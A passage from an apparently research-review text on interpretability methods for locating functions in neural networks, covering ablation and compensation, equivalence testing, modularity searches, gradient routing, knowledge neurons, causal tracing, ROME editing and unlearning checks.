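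Rushing and Nanda doubted that repair had a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does. In four models, they identified one or two neurons that carried slightly more than half of the preference for "true" or "false" when the model judged a statement. They then weakened this signal in steps and measured the contribution of units in later layers:

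contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the neurons no longer distinguish true statements from false ones, and −1 when they carry the opposite signal. The term "own" is the part of a unit's contribution that does not depend on these neurons. The contributions followed straight lines, whereas a backup that switched on only after a failure would stay level and then rise. The lines predicted the results at two intermediate strengths with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. Of 81 units, 68 had a slope γ clearly different from zero. For 52 of these the slope was negative, so the unit's contribution rose as the signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 units counterweights. They conclude that ablation reveals an opposition already present in the intact model.

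Their main evidence comes from one task, and they chose units that promote or suppress words about truth. But some results on backups that look dormant fit their account. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the heads GPT-2 uses to name the person who receives something. Removing the three main heads lowered the model's preference for the right name only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads raised their contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. The backups were already contributing before the removal, and their response grew as more of the main heads were removed.

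Compensation can also occur when no component has been switched off. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, a 2026 study of model compression, it appeared when the experimenters stored the weights of some heads less precisely.

### Looking beyond the strongest responses

Researchers often describe a neuron by reading the texts that activate it most. This can be misleading, as *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) found with an earlier language model. In one collection of text, the top sentences for a neuron suggested that it responded to song titles, but the top sentences from other collections showed different patterns. The paper recommends using several collections.

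A unit's weaker activations may have different meanings from its strongest ones. Earlier researchers had judged from the strongest activations that 31% of units in image networks were polysemantic. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) examined the full range of activations in 128 units and put the figure at about 85%. This shows that looking only at the strongest activations can miss many meanings. It doesn't show that 85% of units have a second role, because a wider range offers more chances to find an unrelated meaning, and some weak activations may have no effect on the output.

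Haider and colleagues tested whether different parts of a unit's activation range matter. Their units were numbers in the residual stream rather than feed-forward neurons. For each topic, they recorded a unit's average activation μ and standard deviation σ, and intervened only when the activation fell between μ − τσ and μ + τσ, where τ sets the width of the range. This did up to 25 percentage points less damage to other topics than disabling the unit at all activations. A unit can therefore contribute to one topic at moderate activations and to another at high ones.

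A search should therefore sample texts from every part of the activation range and from several collections. In many current models, including the four that Ahmad and colleagues studied, a neuron's activation is a product that can be strongly negative or strongly positive, so the search should cover both ends.

### Ranking the damage on ordinary text

The next step is to ablate the group on a large, varied collection of text and record how much the probability of each actual next token changes. This doesn't require guessing what the second role might be, as choosing a benchmark would. It also yields many cases with little effort, since a role that matters for one token in 10,000 should appear about 100 times in a million tokens.

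Suppose an experimenter does this with a group that supposedly tracks plural subjects, and sorts the 1,000 most damaged predictions by kind. The control is a random group whose removal changes the model's predictions equally severely. The numbers are invented:

| Kind of token | Grammar group | Random group |
|---|---|---|
| Verbs that agree with a subject | 640 | 30 |
| Closing brackets in computer code | 150 | 4 |
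| Everything else | 210 | 966 |

The stated role explains the verbs but not the brackets. The experimenter noticed the brackets by looking through the results, so the next step is to test bracket matching on new code. Removing the verbs from the list and ranking the rest again also helps, since a common role can push a rare one out of the top 1,000.

Predictions that improve when the neurons are ablated deserve as much attention as those that get worse. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) trained four small models and ablated neurons that responded selectively to the person or thing performing an action. These neurons helped the smaller models identify who did what, but they interfered with the task in the larger ones, where ablating them improved performance.

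### Testing the description

A written description of the group's role should predict what activates the neurons and what changes when someone intervenes on them. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested both predictions on 300 of the highest-scoring descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. On average, the neurons were active on 64% of the test inputs that fitted their description. Only 50% of the inputs that activated the neurons fitted the description. The second figure is more relevant to whether the neurons have other roles, although the test counted any positive activation, however weak.

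The original scores did not reflect these errors because each was based on ten texts, five of which were random. For example, a neuron might also respond weakly to chess notation, which occurs in 0.1% of texts. The chance that at least one of five random texts contains chess notation is about 0.5%.

They tested the second prediction by copying activations between prompts. If some neurons represent the year in "The year after 2023 is", replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. On most tasks, choosing neurons by their descriptions worked no better than choosing them at random. Choosing neurons whose activations tracked the relevant words worked much better, but still required hundreds of neurons. They found no task in which changing one neuron changed the answer as predicted.

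Arora and colleagues have since found one. They used newer descriptions of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, a larger and more recent model, and asked it 50 questions, such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. One neuron's description mentioned the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Rescaling that neuron's activation changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state for most of the questions. This is strong evidence that the neuron has the role described, but questions about capitals can't show what else it does.

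Researchers now have several automatic ways to score descriptions. *Circuit Insights* (2025) has a language model rate how closely ordinary texts relate to a description, then scores the description by whether the unit responds more to the related texts. It notes that other scores test the effect on the model's output. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) identifies structural shortcuts in the data used for such evaluations, so high scores need checking too.

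### Removing likely backups as well

If other units can make up for the group's loss on a task, the experimenter has to remove them too. Gong and colleagues find candidates by checking which units matter more once the main group is gone:

growth = effect of removing the unit after the group − effect of removing the unit alone

They prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant unit in the intact model, even if one knows its activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it alone. In GPT-2, their score ranked a known backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score based on the intact model. The figure fell to 40% when they removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, so the result depended on which heads were missing and not just on the amount of damage.

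Testing every neuron in Qwen2.5-32B this way would take more than 3.5 million evaluations. A version based on gradients did almost as well on the heads in GPT-2, and might make the search practical for neurons. The method is less reliable elsewhere, where its scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.12, across four kinds of mechanism, with the repair each head actually carried out.

Suppose that removing the grammar group doesn't change the model's arithmetic score, removing the group's likely backups lowers the score by 3 points, and removing both lowers it by 28. The extra 25-point drop suggests that the group contributes to arithmetic. To check that the model isn't just failing from too much damage, the experimenter can remove the same backups together with a random group whose removal is equally damaging. Gong and colleagues found a similar excess in GPT-2, where removing the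 main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

### Comparing kinds of error

Two ablations can lower a score equally but cause quite different mistakes. Leaving out a carried digit in a sum suggests a problem with arithmetic, whereas repeating the question or changing the subject suggests a broader problem.

Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, compared errors in this way, with a test based on the symptoms of people with aphasia. In five models with about a billion weights each, they set between 25% and 100% of a weight matrix to zero in one layer at a time. Another language model labelled the symptoms in the damaged models' answers. Answers showed at least one symptom about as often after damage to attention (56.8%) as after damage to feed-forward blocks (59.4%). But feed-forward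 damage caused more answers that were unclear, formulaic or off the topic, while attention damage caused more problems with fluency and the form of words.

These differences were modest, and some details depended on which model did the labelling. Weight matrices are also much larger than the groups of neurons considered here. The same comparison would still be useful for such a group, because a cluster of unusual errors could reveal a second role even if the total score barely changes.

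Damaging one layer of a model with 7 billion weights produced no detectable effect, but damaging several layers did. The first result alone might have suggested that these layers do nothing the test could measure.

### What a null result rules out

"No significant effect" means that the data are compatible with no effect. They may also be compatible with a large one. Suppose an experimenter ablates a group, asks 300 independent questions and sees no answer change. If ablation actually changed 1% of answers, the chance of seeing no change would be

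0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

So with 95% confidence, the experimenter can rule out only rates above about 1%. In general, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of questions, or higher if the questions are not independent, for example because they are variations on one sentence.

Rare roles are much harder to exclude. If a group matters on one prompt in 10,000, the chance that 1,000 random prompts all miss the role is

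0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

It takes about 30,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of including at least one relevant case, and the experimenter still has to notice it. Sampling unusual texts is more efficient, but only if they happen to include the right kind.

For average scores, an equivalence test asks the appropriate question. The experimenter first chooses a margin, the largest change that would be too small to matter, and then checks whether the data exclude anything larger in either direction. At the usual 5% level, this means that the whole 90% confidence interval must lie inside the margin. The table uses a margin of 2 points and the same variation between questions as the sample-size example in the first section:

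| Questions | Measured loss | 90% interval | Significant loss? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.0 | −2.9 to 4.9 | No | No |
| 5,000 | 0.5 | −0.3 to 1.3 | No | Yes |
| 20,000 | 1.0 | 0.6 to 1.4 | Yes | Yes |

The test with 200 questions finds no significant loss, but it can't rule out a loss of 4 points. The test with 20,000 finds a real loss and shows that it is smaller than the margin. The experimenter has to fix the margin beforehand, because otherwise they could look at the first interval and then choose a margin of 5 points to fit it.

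With this much variation, a group that has no effect needs about 2,400 questions to have an 80% chance of passing. If the claim covers ten tasks, the group has to pass on all of them. Ten independent tests with an 80% chance each would all pass only about 11% of the time, so each task needs more questions. Even then, an average change within 2 points could hide a complete failure on 1% of the questions, so an equivalence test complements the search for rare roles but can't replace it.

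### Neurons or directions

Some second roles may exist only because neurons are the wrong unit. In the example with two neurons, subtracting the average of the two activations from each removes the direction they share. Chess notation changes from (1, 1) to (0, 0), which removes it. An English plural subject changes from (1, 0) to (½, −½), so n₁ − n₂ is still 1, and French is preserved in the same way. Removing this direction therefore affects one feature, whereas removing neuron 1 affects two. But removing a direction can also affect two features. Later layers read plural subjects and French in opposite directions along the same line, so removing that line erases both.

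Barez and colleagues report that many features learned from model activations are more likely than neurons to have a single meaning, and that some influence behaviour. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, Oskin (2026) built a small model in which some hidden units combine two inputs by an explicit rule, such as "A but not B". Even in that model, most of these inputs were directions with several meanings. The model used the features that the readable units tracked, although the individual units were redundant.

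Arora and colleagues, however, found that circuits of neurons were as small and accurate as circuits of learned features on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, once they used relevance patching. About 200 neurons reproduced the model's preference almost perfectly, and removing them almost eliminated that preference. Neurons also have the advantage of being part of the model, while learned features only approximate its activations and leave an error that nobody can interpret.

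Their main comparison covers four sentence patterns for one rule of grammar, and it doesn't contradict the evidence for superposition. In the two-neuron example, each feature needs at most two neurons, but both neurons help represent more than one feature. Arora and colleagues point out that learned features can also have several meanings, so a direction that seems to have one role needs the same search for a second role as a group of neurons does.

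## Modules found from a network's structure or built in by training

Most of the searches described so far begin with a group of neurons that someone already suspects of having a role. Researchers can also divide a whole network into parts without naming an ability in advance, then look for roles among the parts. Or they can train a network so that an ability develops in neurons they have chosen, which gives them a known answer to check the tests against.

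### Dividing a network by its connections

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated a network as a graph. The neurons are points, and the size of the weight between two neurons is the strength of their link. They then used a clustering algorithm to look for groups with strong links inside and weak links to the rest of the network. Their measure adds up one fraction per group:

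n-cut = sum over groups of (strength of links leaving the group) / (total link strength of its neurons)

A low n-cut means the groups are well separated. If a network had 12 equal groups and its links were spread evenly, 11/12 of each group's link strength would leave it, and the n-cut would be 11. Small networks for recognising handwritten digits started lower, at 10.2 to 10.4 before training, because chance variation lets the algorithm find slightly better separated groups. Training lowered the n-cut in nearly all of these networks.

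Uneven weights alone can lower the n-cut, so Filan and colleagues also shuffled the weights within each layer and clustered the shuffled networks. Small networks trained with dropout, which disables random neurons during training, were usually better separated than their shuffled copies, as were large published image classifiers, but most medium-sized classifiers were not.

Removing connections should make a network easier to divide into separate parts, because each neuron can then affect fewer others and fewer routes lead from an input to an output. To test this, Filan and colleagues set 90% of the weights to zero during training. The n-cut fell in fully connected networks, but pruned small convolutional networks were no better separated than shuffled copies with as many zeros. Very sparse weights can therefore produce small, separate parts even if training has not sorted the network's functions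 into them.

### Important groups without a clear role

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested whether such clusters do anything in particular by removing them from image classifiers one layer at a time. They compared each cluster with 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer, and counted it as important if removing it lowered accuracy more than removing the random groups did. They also measured how unevenly accuracy dropped across image classes, since removing a group used only to recognise aeroplanes should affect that class most.

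One of their statistics rises when unusually many clusters rank near the top of their comparison groups. Another compares typical sizes:

effect = average of 2x / (x + μ)

where x is the measurement for a cluster and μ is the average for its random groups. A value of 1 means no difference. These are the results for clusters based on weights across the whole network:

| Network | Rank statistic for importance (chance: 0.98) | Effect for importance | Effect for unevenness across classes |
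|---|---|---|---|
| Small, handwritten digits | 2.13 | 1.12 | 0.70 |
| VGG, small photographs | 1.50 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| VGG-16, large photographs | 2.54 | 1.21 | 0.79 |
| ResNet18, large photographs | 1.42 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

All four networks contain more highly important clusters than expected by chance, but in two of them the typical cluster matters less than a random group of neurons. The last column is evidence against simple specialisation by class, because removing a cluster usually spread the damage more evenly over the classes than removing random neurons did.

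The clusters might still have roles that cut across classes, such as detecting a texture. Hod and colleagues therefore generated an image for each cluster that excites all its neurons as strongly as possible. In most networks, the clusters responded more strongly to their images than random groups did to theirs, so the neurons in a cluster probably respond to something in common. That could be a feature with no name, or the neurons could be near-copies of one another. Hod and colleagues doubt that near-copies explain the whole effect, because networks trained in a way that should produce fewer of them often gave stronger results. They acknowledge that an important and coherent cluster need not have a role that people can understand, and that their method does not identify one. A structural cluster can therefore pass both tests without having one role, which is the positive half of the claim.

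### Masks that keep only the weights a task needs

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, argue that clustering neurons can miss the function entirely. A neuron may carry signals for several computations, like a wire, while the weights on either side of it do separate work. They therefore looked for separate sets of weights rather than groups of neurons.

Their method freezes a trained network and gives every weight a probability of being kept, starting at 0.9. It then trains these probabilities on one task, with a penalty for keeping weights. The resulting mask either keeps or removes each weight, so the search cannot change what the weights compute by rescaling them. The mask tests whether the kept weights are sufficient for the task, and reversing it ablates those weights and leaves the rest.

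Csordás and colleagues set two criteria for a modular network. It should use different parts for different functions and reuse the same part when it needs the same function again. To test the first, they trained networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers and give only the last two digits of the answer. The two operations shared more weights near the input and output than in the middle layers. When they kept only the addition weights in a feed-forward network, it tended to add even when instructed to multiply.

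For reuse, they trained networks to calculate both a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. A single adder could have served both. They found masks for the two sums and removed each set of weights in turn. Here is the accuracy that remained, in a feed-forward network and in an LSTM, which processes its input over several steps:

| Weights removed | Feed-forward: a + b | Feed-forward: c + d | LSTM: a + b | LSTM: c + d |
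|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those for a + b | 20% | 94% | 2% | 100% |
| Those for c + d | 92% | 21% | 99% | 2% |

This is a crossover double dissociation between two groups that perform the same operation. The first group could fairly be described as adding the first pair, but describing it as "does addition" would wrongly imply that the network adds nowhere else. Csordás and colleagues suggest that sending different inputs to one shared adder is harder for a network to learn than building a second adder.

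Spare capacity may have made this duplication easy. When the researchers trained a network on one scrambled version of handwritten digits after another, it shared few weights between versions until it had no free weights left. A language model that has to fit many abilities into limited capacity might share more weights between them.

The masks also identified specialised weights, whereas the clusters of Hod and colleagues mostly lacked specialisation. In image classifiers, removing the weights that only one class needed greatly reduced accuracy on that class and hardly affected the others. Without the weights for aeroplanes, the network labelled many aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds. Failing to find specialised clusters is therefore weak evidence that a network has no specialised parts.

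Masks carry the opposite risk, because a search over so many weights might assemble a subnetwork that does a task in a way the intact network never does. The ablations make this unlikely for the two adders, because removing the weights destroyed the ability. Running the same search on an untrained network would show how much the search can create by itself.

### Searching language models for modules

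Graph clustering is harder to apply to a transformer because its feed-forward neurons connect only to the shared residual stream, not directly to one another. Recent searches have relied on neuron activity instead. *Configurable Foundation Models* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reported specialised neurons and functional groupings in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, objected that the groups found in such work overlap considerably. They recorded the activations of all neurons in three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, on a varied set of instructions. Their algorithm divides the neurons and the texts into matching pairs of groups, so that each group of neurons is highly active on its own group of texts. It alternates between moving neurons and moving texts, and stops when no move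 improves the score:

score = average activation within the pairs × balance of the pairs' sizes

The second factor is included because the first alone can produce one huge module and many tiny ones. A language model then names each module by summarising the texts that activate it most. With 10 modules, one was named algorithmic programming, and with 20 it split into several, including one for analysing and debugging code.

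To check that the modules carry information, Yu and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise a text's category from the average activity of each module. With 20 modules in the largest model, it was right 81.8% of the time. The best of the standard clustering methods reached 79.9%, so most of this accuracy does not depend on their method of dividing the neurons.

The modules are separate because the algorithm allows each neuron to belong to only one. Yu and colleagues present this as a way to find a neuron's main function, and say that further analysis could find others. The algorithm would return ten separate modules even if every neuron served all ten functions. Shuffling each neuron's activations across the texts and running the search again would show how high the score can get without any real modules.

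Requiring modules of similar size also limits what the search can find. With ten modules, each contains about a tenth of the neurons, roughly a hundred times the share in the main groups of Han and colleagues. The evidence also comes from activity, so it has the same weakness as a localizer's ranking. Someone would still have to ablate each module and test the other nine functions.

### Training an ability into chosen neurons

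Training normally adjusts every weight in a model. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) blocks some of these adjustments, depending on the training text. If text about viruses can change only certain neurons, knowledge about viruses should develop in those neurons.

The first test used a small network that compresses images of digits into 32 numbers and reconstructs them. Training routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the numbers and 5 to 9 to the other. A new decoder trained on the second half alone could reconstruct 5 to 9, but it produced almost the same blur for every digit from 0 to 4. Training a new decoder is a stricter test than ablation because it can detect information that the original network might not have used.

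In a language model with 0.7 billion weights, they routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Then they ablated those neurons. Afterwards they trained the damaged model briefly on ordinary web text and on two virology examples. Loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual next token:

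| Text | Extra loss after ablation | Extra loss after brief retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | 1.687 | 0.182 |
| Virology, leaving out the 20 routed tokens | 1.638 | 0.171 |
| Ordinary web text | 1.939 | 0.032 |

Ablating the neurons hurt the model's predictions more on ordinary text than on virology, so the ablation's specificity was negative. In a damage table, the neurons would look like a support group, even though the experimenters had built them to hold virology. After retraining, the typical probability of the right token was about 17% below its original level on virology and 3% below on ordinary text.

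The virology neurons may have taken on other roles, which would explain why removing them harmed performance on ordinary text. This was possible because the routing kept virology out of the other neurons in those layers but did not keep other subjects out of the virology neurons. Alternatively, removing them may have put later layers into an unfamiliar state. The quick recovery fits this second explanation, but retraining could also have taught the lost roles to other neurons.

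*Memorization Sinks* (2025) found a similar problem when it used this approach to confine memorised passages to chosen neurons. The model performed worse than an ordinary one even with those neurons in place, and the longer it trained, the more removing them harmed its general performance. If the chosen neurons stay active while the rest of the model learns, the rest can come to depend on them.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) adds a step that should prevent this. Text on the target subject still trains only the chosen parts, but the method sets those parts to zero while training on some of the other text, so the model has to learn to process that text without them. This trains the chosen parts to have no other role, at least for the kinds of text used in that step.

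They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 neurons in each layer. In one experiment they confined Spanish to these parts of a model that also learned English, and left some of the Spanish text unlabelled. After they ablated these parts, a model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens did about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, 0.7% as many. In the main comparisons they corrected for the overall probability the ablated model gave each token, because a model that merely avoided Spanish words might otherwise have seemed to have lost its knowledge of Spanish.

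A second experiment confined knowledge of biology in a model of 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. After ablation, the model did worse on biology than a model trained without the articles labelled as biology, and worse even than one trained without those on medicine, chemistry and the environment as well. On those neighbouring subjects, its loss lay between those of the two comparison models, so the ablation did not remove biology alone. On general subjects, the drop in performance was equivalent to wasting about 5% of the computing used for training.

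The ablated model also took as long to relearn biology as the model trained without any of the four subjects, which suggests that little of the knowledge had survived in other parts. Both models in the study were small, and the evidence is about predicting text, so it doesn't establish how cleanly anyone could confine an ability such as planning an experiment to one part of a model.

### Experts trained for one subject

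A mixture-of-experts model already has separate parts, because each layer contains several feed-forward blocks, called experts. An obvious way to give an expert a role is to train it on a single subject. Cloud and colleagues tested this with children's stories, using one expert for stories that mention forests or trees and another for the rest.

Ablating the forest expert made the model worse at forest stories when every forest story had the right label, but better at them when some labels were missing. In the second case, the other expert had learned from the unlabelled forest stories and from a much larger number of other stories, so it could handle forest stories better than the forest expert could. *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2026) applies the idea of specialist experts to different kinds of reasoning. Its experts are also named for what they were meant to learn, and only a damage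 table can show whether the other experts can work without a given one.

More recent designs combine experts with gradient routing. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), hazardous text updates only a set of removable experts, while general text trains the original experts with the removable ones blocked. This blocking serves the same purpose as the zeroing step of Shilov and colleagues, because it makes the original experts learn to work without the removable ones.

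### Lesions in mixture-of-experts and ordinary models

Experts might also specialise without this kind of routing. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, with OLMo, an ordinary model with the same number of layers and the same training texts. OLMoE has 16 layers of 64 experts and uses eight experts per layer for each token.

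They trained copies of each model on transcripts from people with two kinds of aphasia: Broca's, which makes speech halting and ungrammatical, and Wernicke's, which leaves speech fluent but conveying little meaning. For each kind, they ranked the model's units (experts in OLMoE, single neurons in OLMo) by how strongly this training acted on their weights. They then damaged up to 2% of the units in the original models, mainly by replacing their weights with random values. They gave the damaged models a text version of a clinical language test scored from 0 to 100.

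In both models, damaging the chosen units lowered the score more than damaging random ones. In OLMo, the two kinds of damage soon led to similarly low scores. In OLMoE, damage to the Wernicke units lowered the score faster, and the gap was still growing at 2%. Wang and colleagues conclude that language functions are easier to separate in the mixture-of-experts model.

The experiment is weak evidence for that conclusion. Detecting a crossover would require separate scores for grammar and meaning, not a single total score. In OLMo, the two curves may have met because both were near the lowest score the test can measure. The examples of damaged speech do look different, but they come from one prompt, "How are you today?", which OLMoE answered with just "Yes" after Broca damage.

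The units also differ greatly in size. An expert is a whole feed-forward block, and 2% of OLMoE's experts is about 20 blocks. Damage to an expert does not directly affect tokens that the model sends to other experts in that layer, whereas every token passes through every neuron in OLMo. Wang and colleagues note that this selection of experts could make damage look local even if the functions are not separate. Damaging small groups of neurons inside the experts, and scoring several abilities separately, would make the comparison fairer.

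### Checking the tests against a known answer

A test of specialisation should find a module where one exists. Filan and colleagues tried to create modules by training networks on images of two digits side by side. Some networks had to add the digits, so they could process each half separately before combining the results. Others saw the same digit in both halves and only had to name it. The networks trained to add were better separated than the others relative to their shuffled copies, though their n-cuts were no lower. Hod and colleagues found that almost all the clusters in the first layer of such networks responded mainly to one half of the image.

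These results are encouraging, but the task only makes it useful for the network to divide the work. Gradient routing comes closer to providing a known answer because the experimenter decides which text trains which neurons. Shilov and colleagues used their Spanish model to check whether the size of the training signal reveals the module. With all masks switched off, Spanish text produced a much stronger signal in the reserved weights than English text did. In the remaining weights, the two languages differed little, even though ablation had shown that those weights contained little Spanish. The test therefore identified the module easily but was a poor guide to what the other weights contained.

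A test should also avoid false positives. Filan and colleagues sometimes obtained an n-cut close to zero because a few neurons had become almost disconnected from the rest of the network. They retrained those networks because the score did not reflect how most of the network was organised.

A fuller check would be to train two copies of a language model on the same text, one with a built-in Spanish module and one without. The experimenter would then run a localizer, causal tracing and ablation on both, and see which methods find the reserved neurons in the first copy. A group found in the second copy would not necessarily be a false alarm, because ordinary training might have produced a Spanish group. A made-up category, such as a random half of the English texts, would give a clearer test for false alarms, because no group should exist for it.

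A built-in module may do more than its builders intended. Cloud and colleagues trained a model in which the word "California" could affect only one number in the stream across several middle layers. After training, the words most closely aligned with that number included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which the researchers had not routed there. A test based only on their label, "California", would miss part of what the model had learned.

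## What localisation allows in editing and removing abilities

Some researchers build modules into a model so that they can delete them later. Most models have no such modules, so anyone who wants to change one fact or ability in a finished model must first decide which weights to change. It seems natural to start by finding where the model stores it, and researchers first tried this with facts.

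### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, studied BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks. For a fact such as Dublin being the capital of Ireland, they used integrated gradients to score each neuron's effect on the probability of the right answer, with 20 steps between zero and the neuron's normal activation. They repeated this for about nine phrasings of each fact and kept only the neurons that scored highly on most of them, to exclude neurons that respond to the wording. That left about four of BERT's 36,864 neurons per fact. Two facts of the same kind, such as two capitals, shared an average of 1.2 of these neurons, compared with 0.1 for two facts of different kinds.

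When Dai and colleagues set a fact's neurons to zero, the probability of the right answer fell by 29% on average, and doubling the neurons' activations raised it by 31%. They also tried to rewrite facts by subtracting the old answer's vector from each neuron's output vector and adding eight times the new answer's vector. The model then gave the new answer in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they changed random neurons.

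"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" tried to erase a whole kind of fact by zeroing the output vectors of the 20 neurons that recurred most often across facts of that kind. For birthplaces, perplexity rose from 1,450 to 2,996, and perplexity on other facts rose by only 1.1%. But a perplexity of 1,450 suggests that the model knew few birthplaces to begin with. For citizenship, perplexity rose by 37% from a starting value of 28, and perplexity on other facts rose by 4%.

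Later work casts doubt on the idea that each fact has its own neurons. *Knowledge Localization* (2024) found that many facts have no fixed set of neurons, because the neurons change with the wording of the question. *Darkness Visible* (2026) repeated the scoring on 20 prompts in one layer. On average, 7.3 of the top 20 neurons for each prompt belonged to the same group of 27, about 40 times as many as expected by chance. Zeroing the top 20 raised the right answer's probability by 8 points. The paper concludes that these neurons push the model towards function words, and that the facts come through attention. The sample is small, but the result shows that a neuron can strongly influence an answer without storing it.

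### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They ran GPT-2 XL on sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then again with random noise added to the tokens for "The Space Needle", which made "Seattle" less likely. In the noisy run, they restored one internal state at a time to its value from the first run and measured how much of the lost probability this recovered. Over 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by 18.6 points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

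They concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers recall facts about the subject, and tested this by writing new facts into a single block. Their editing method, ROME, changes the matrix W that turns the neurons' activations into the block's output:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Here k is the vector of the neurons' activations for the subject, and C is the matrix of products of every pair of activations, summed over a sample of ordinary text. Λ is a vector scaled so that the subject produces the output for the new answer. For another subject, with activations k′, the output changes by Λ × (C⁻¹k)ᵀk′.

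This change can be zero even if both subjects use the same neurons. Suppose one subject gives two neurons activations of 2 and 1, another gives them 1 and 2, and the sample contains only these two subjects. Then C⁻¹k for the first subject is (2/3, −1/3). The edit applies at full strength to the first subject, since 2 × 2/3 − 1 × 1/3 = 1, and not at all to the second, since 1 × 2/3 − 2 × 1/3 = 0. So this kind of edit can work on neurons that have other roles, as long as different subjects produce sufficiently different patterns of activation.

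### Where tracing points and where editing works

If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, editing there should work best. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, completes correctly. They traced each fact, edited it at nine different layers in turn, and scored each edit by

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

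where p is the probability of the new, false answer. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in this score, the tracing effect explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to rewrite, with a correlation of −0.13.

Part of the reason may be that ROME left little variation to explain. Its average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so the choice of layer probably matters mostly because the last layer is a bad one. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In those tests, tracing explained at most 3.2 percentage points more of the variation than the choice of layer alone.

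The result is possible because every layer adds to the same stream. Suppose layers 5 to 9 together add 6 units in favour of "Seattle", and an edit to layer 12 adds 10 units in favour of "Paris". The model then outputs "Paris", although the weights that produced "Seattle" are unchanged. Hase and colleagues suggest that edits at many layers, before or after those that normally supply a fact, can override it in this way. Meng and colleagues had themselves proposed that any middle layer could hold any fact. Tracing shows which layers carry the information in the intact model, but someone editing the model needs to know where a change would have the desired effect.

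Later results are mixed. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites follow-up work that confirmed the finding in other models, and chooses layers by their gradients instead. In contrast, *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that edits were better and more specific in places with larger tracing effects. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.98 between tracing effects and editing success across the layers of one model, but only 0.33 in another, because edits to that model worked well over a much wider range of layers.

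These findings conflict less than they seem to. A comparison across layers tests whether tracing finds a good region for facts in general, while Hase and colleagues tested whether it finds the best layer for a particular fact. Tracing may be too unstable to find that layer. In examples from *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), it located the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the phrasing.

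A successful edit is weak evidence that the model normally carries out the edited ability at that location. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* searches for the best possible edit at a given location and describes a case where the evidence from editing looked strong but the localisation was clearly wrong.

### Blocking an ability and removing it

Overriding a fact is enough to correct an answer, but it may not be enough to remove a dangerous ability. A group of neurons might only read out information that other neurons supply. Ablating it blocks the ability, but a little retraining could create another way to read the information out. In this invented example, two ablations look the same until the experimenter retrains the model on unrelated subjects:

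| Neurons ablated | Loss on the target at once | Loss after brief retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Those that read out the information | 40 | 5 |
| All those that hold it | 40 | 38 |

The retraining texts must not contain the removed material, or the model could learn it again from them. If they do contain it, the experimenter should compare how fast the model relearns it with how fast a model that never had the ability learns it.

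*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) applies this reasoning to facts. It proposes changing the layers that look a fact up rather than those that extract it for the answer, because an attacker might find another way to extract a fact that remains in the residual stream. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, argue that researchers should check whether the weights that encode the knowledge have changed, as well as testing the model's behaviour.

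### Does changing the right place help?

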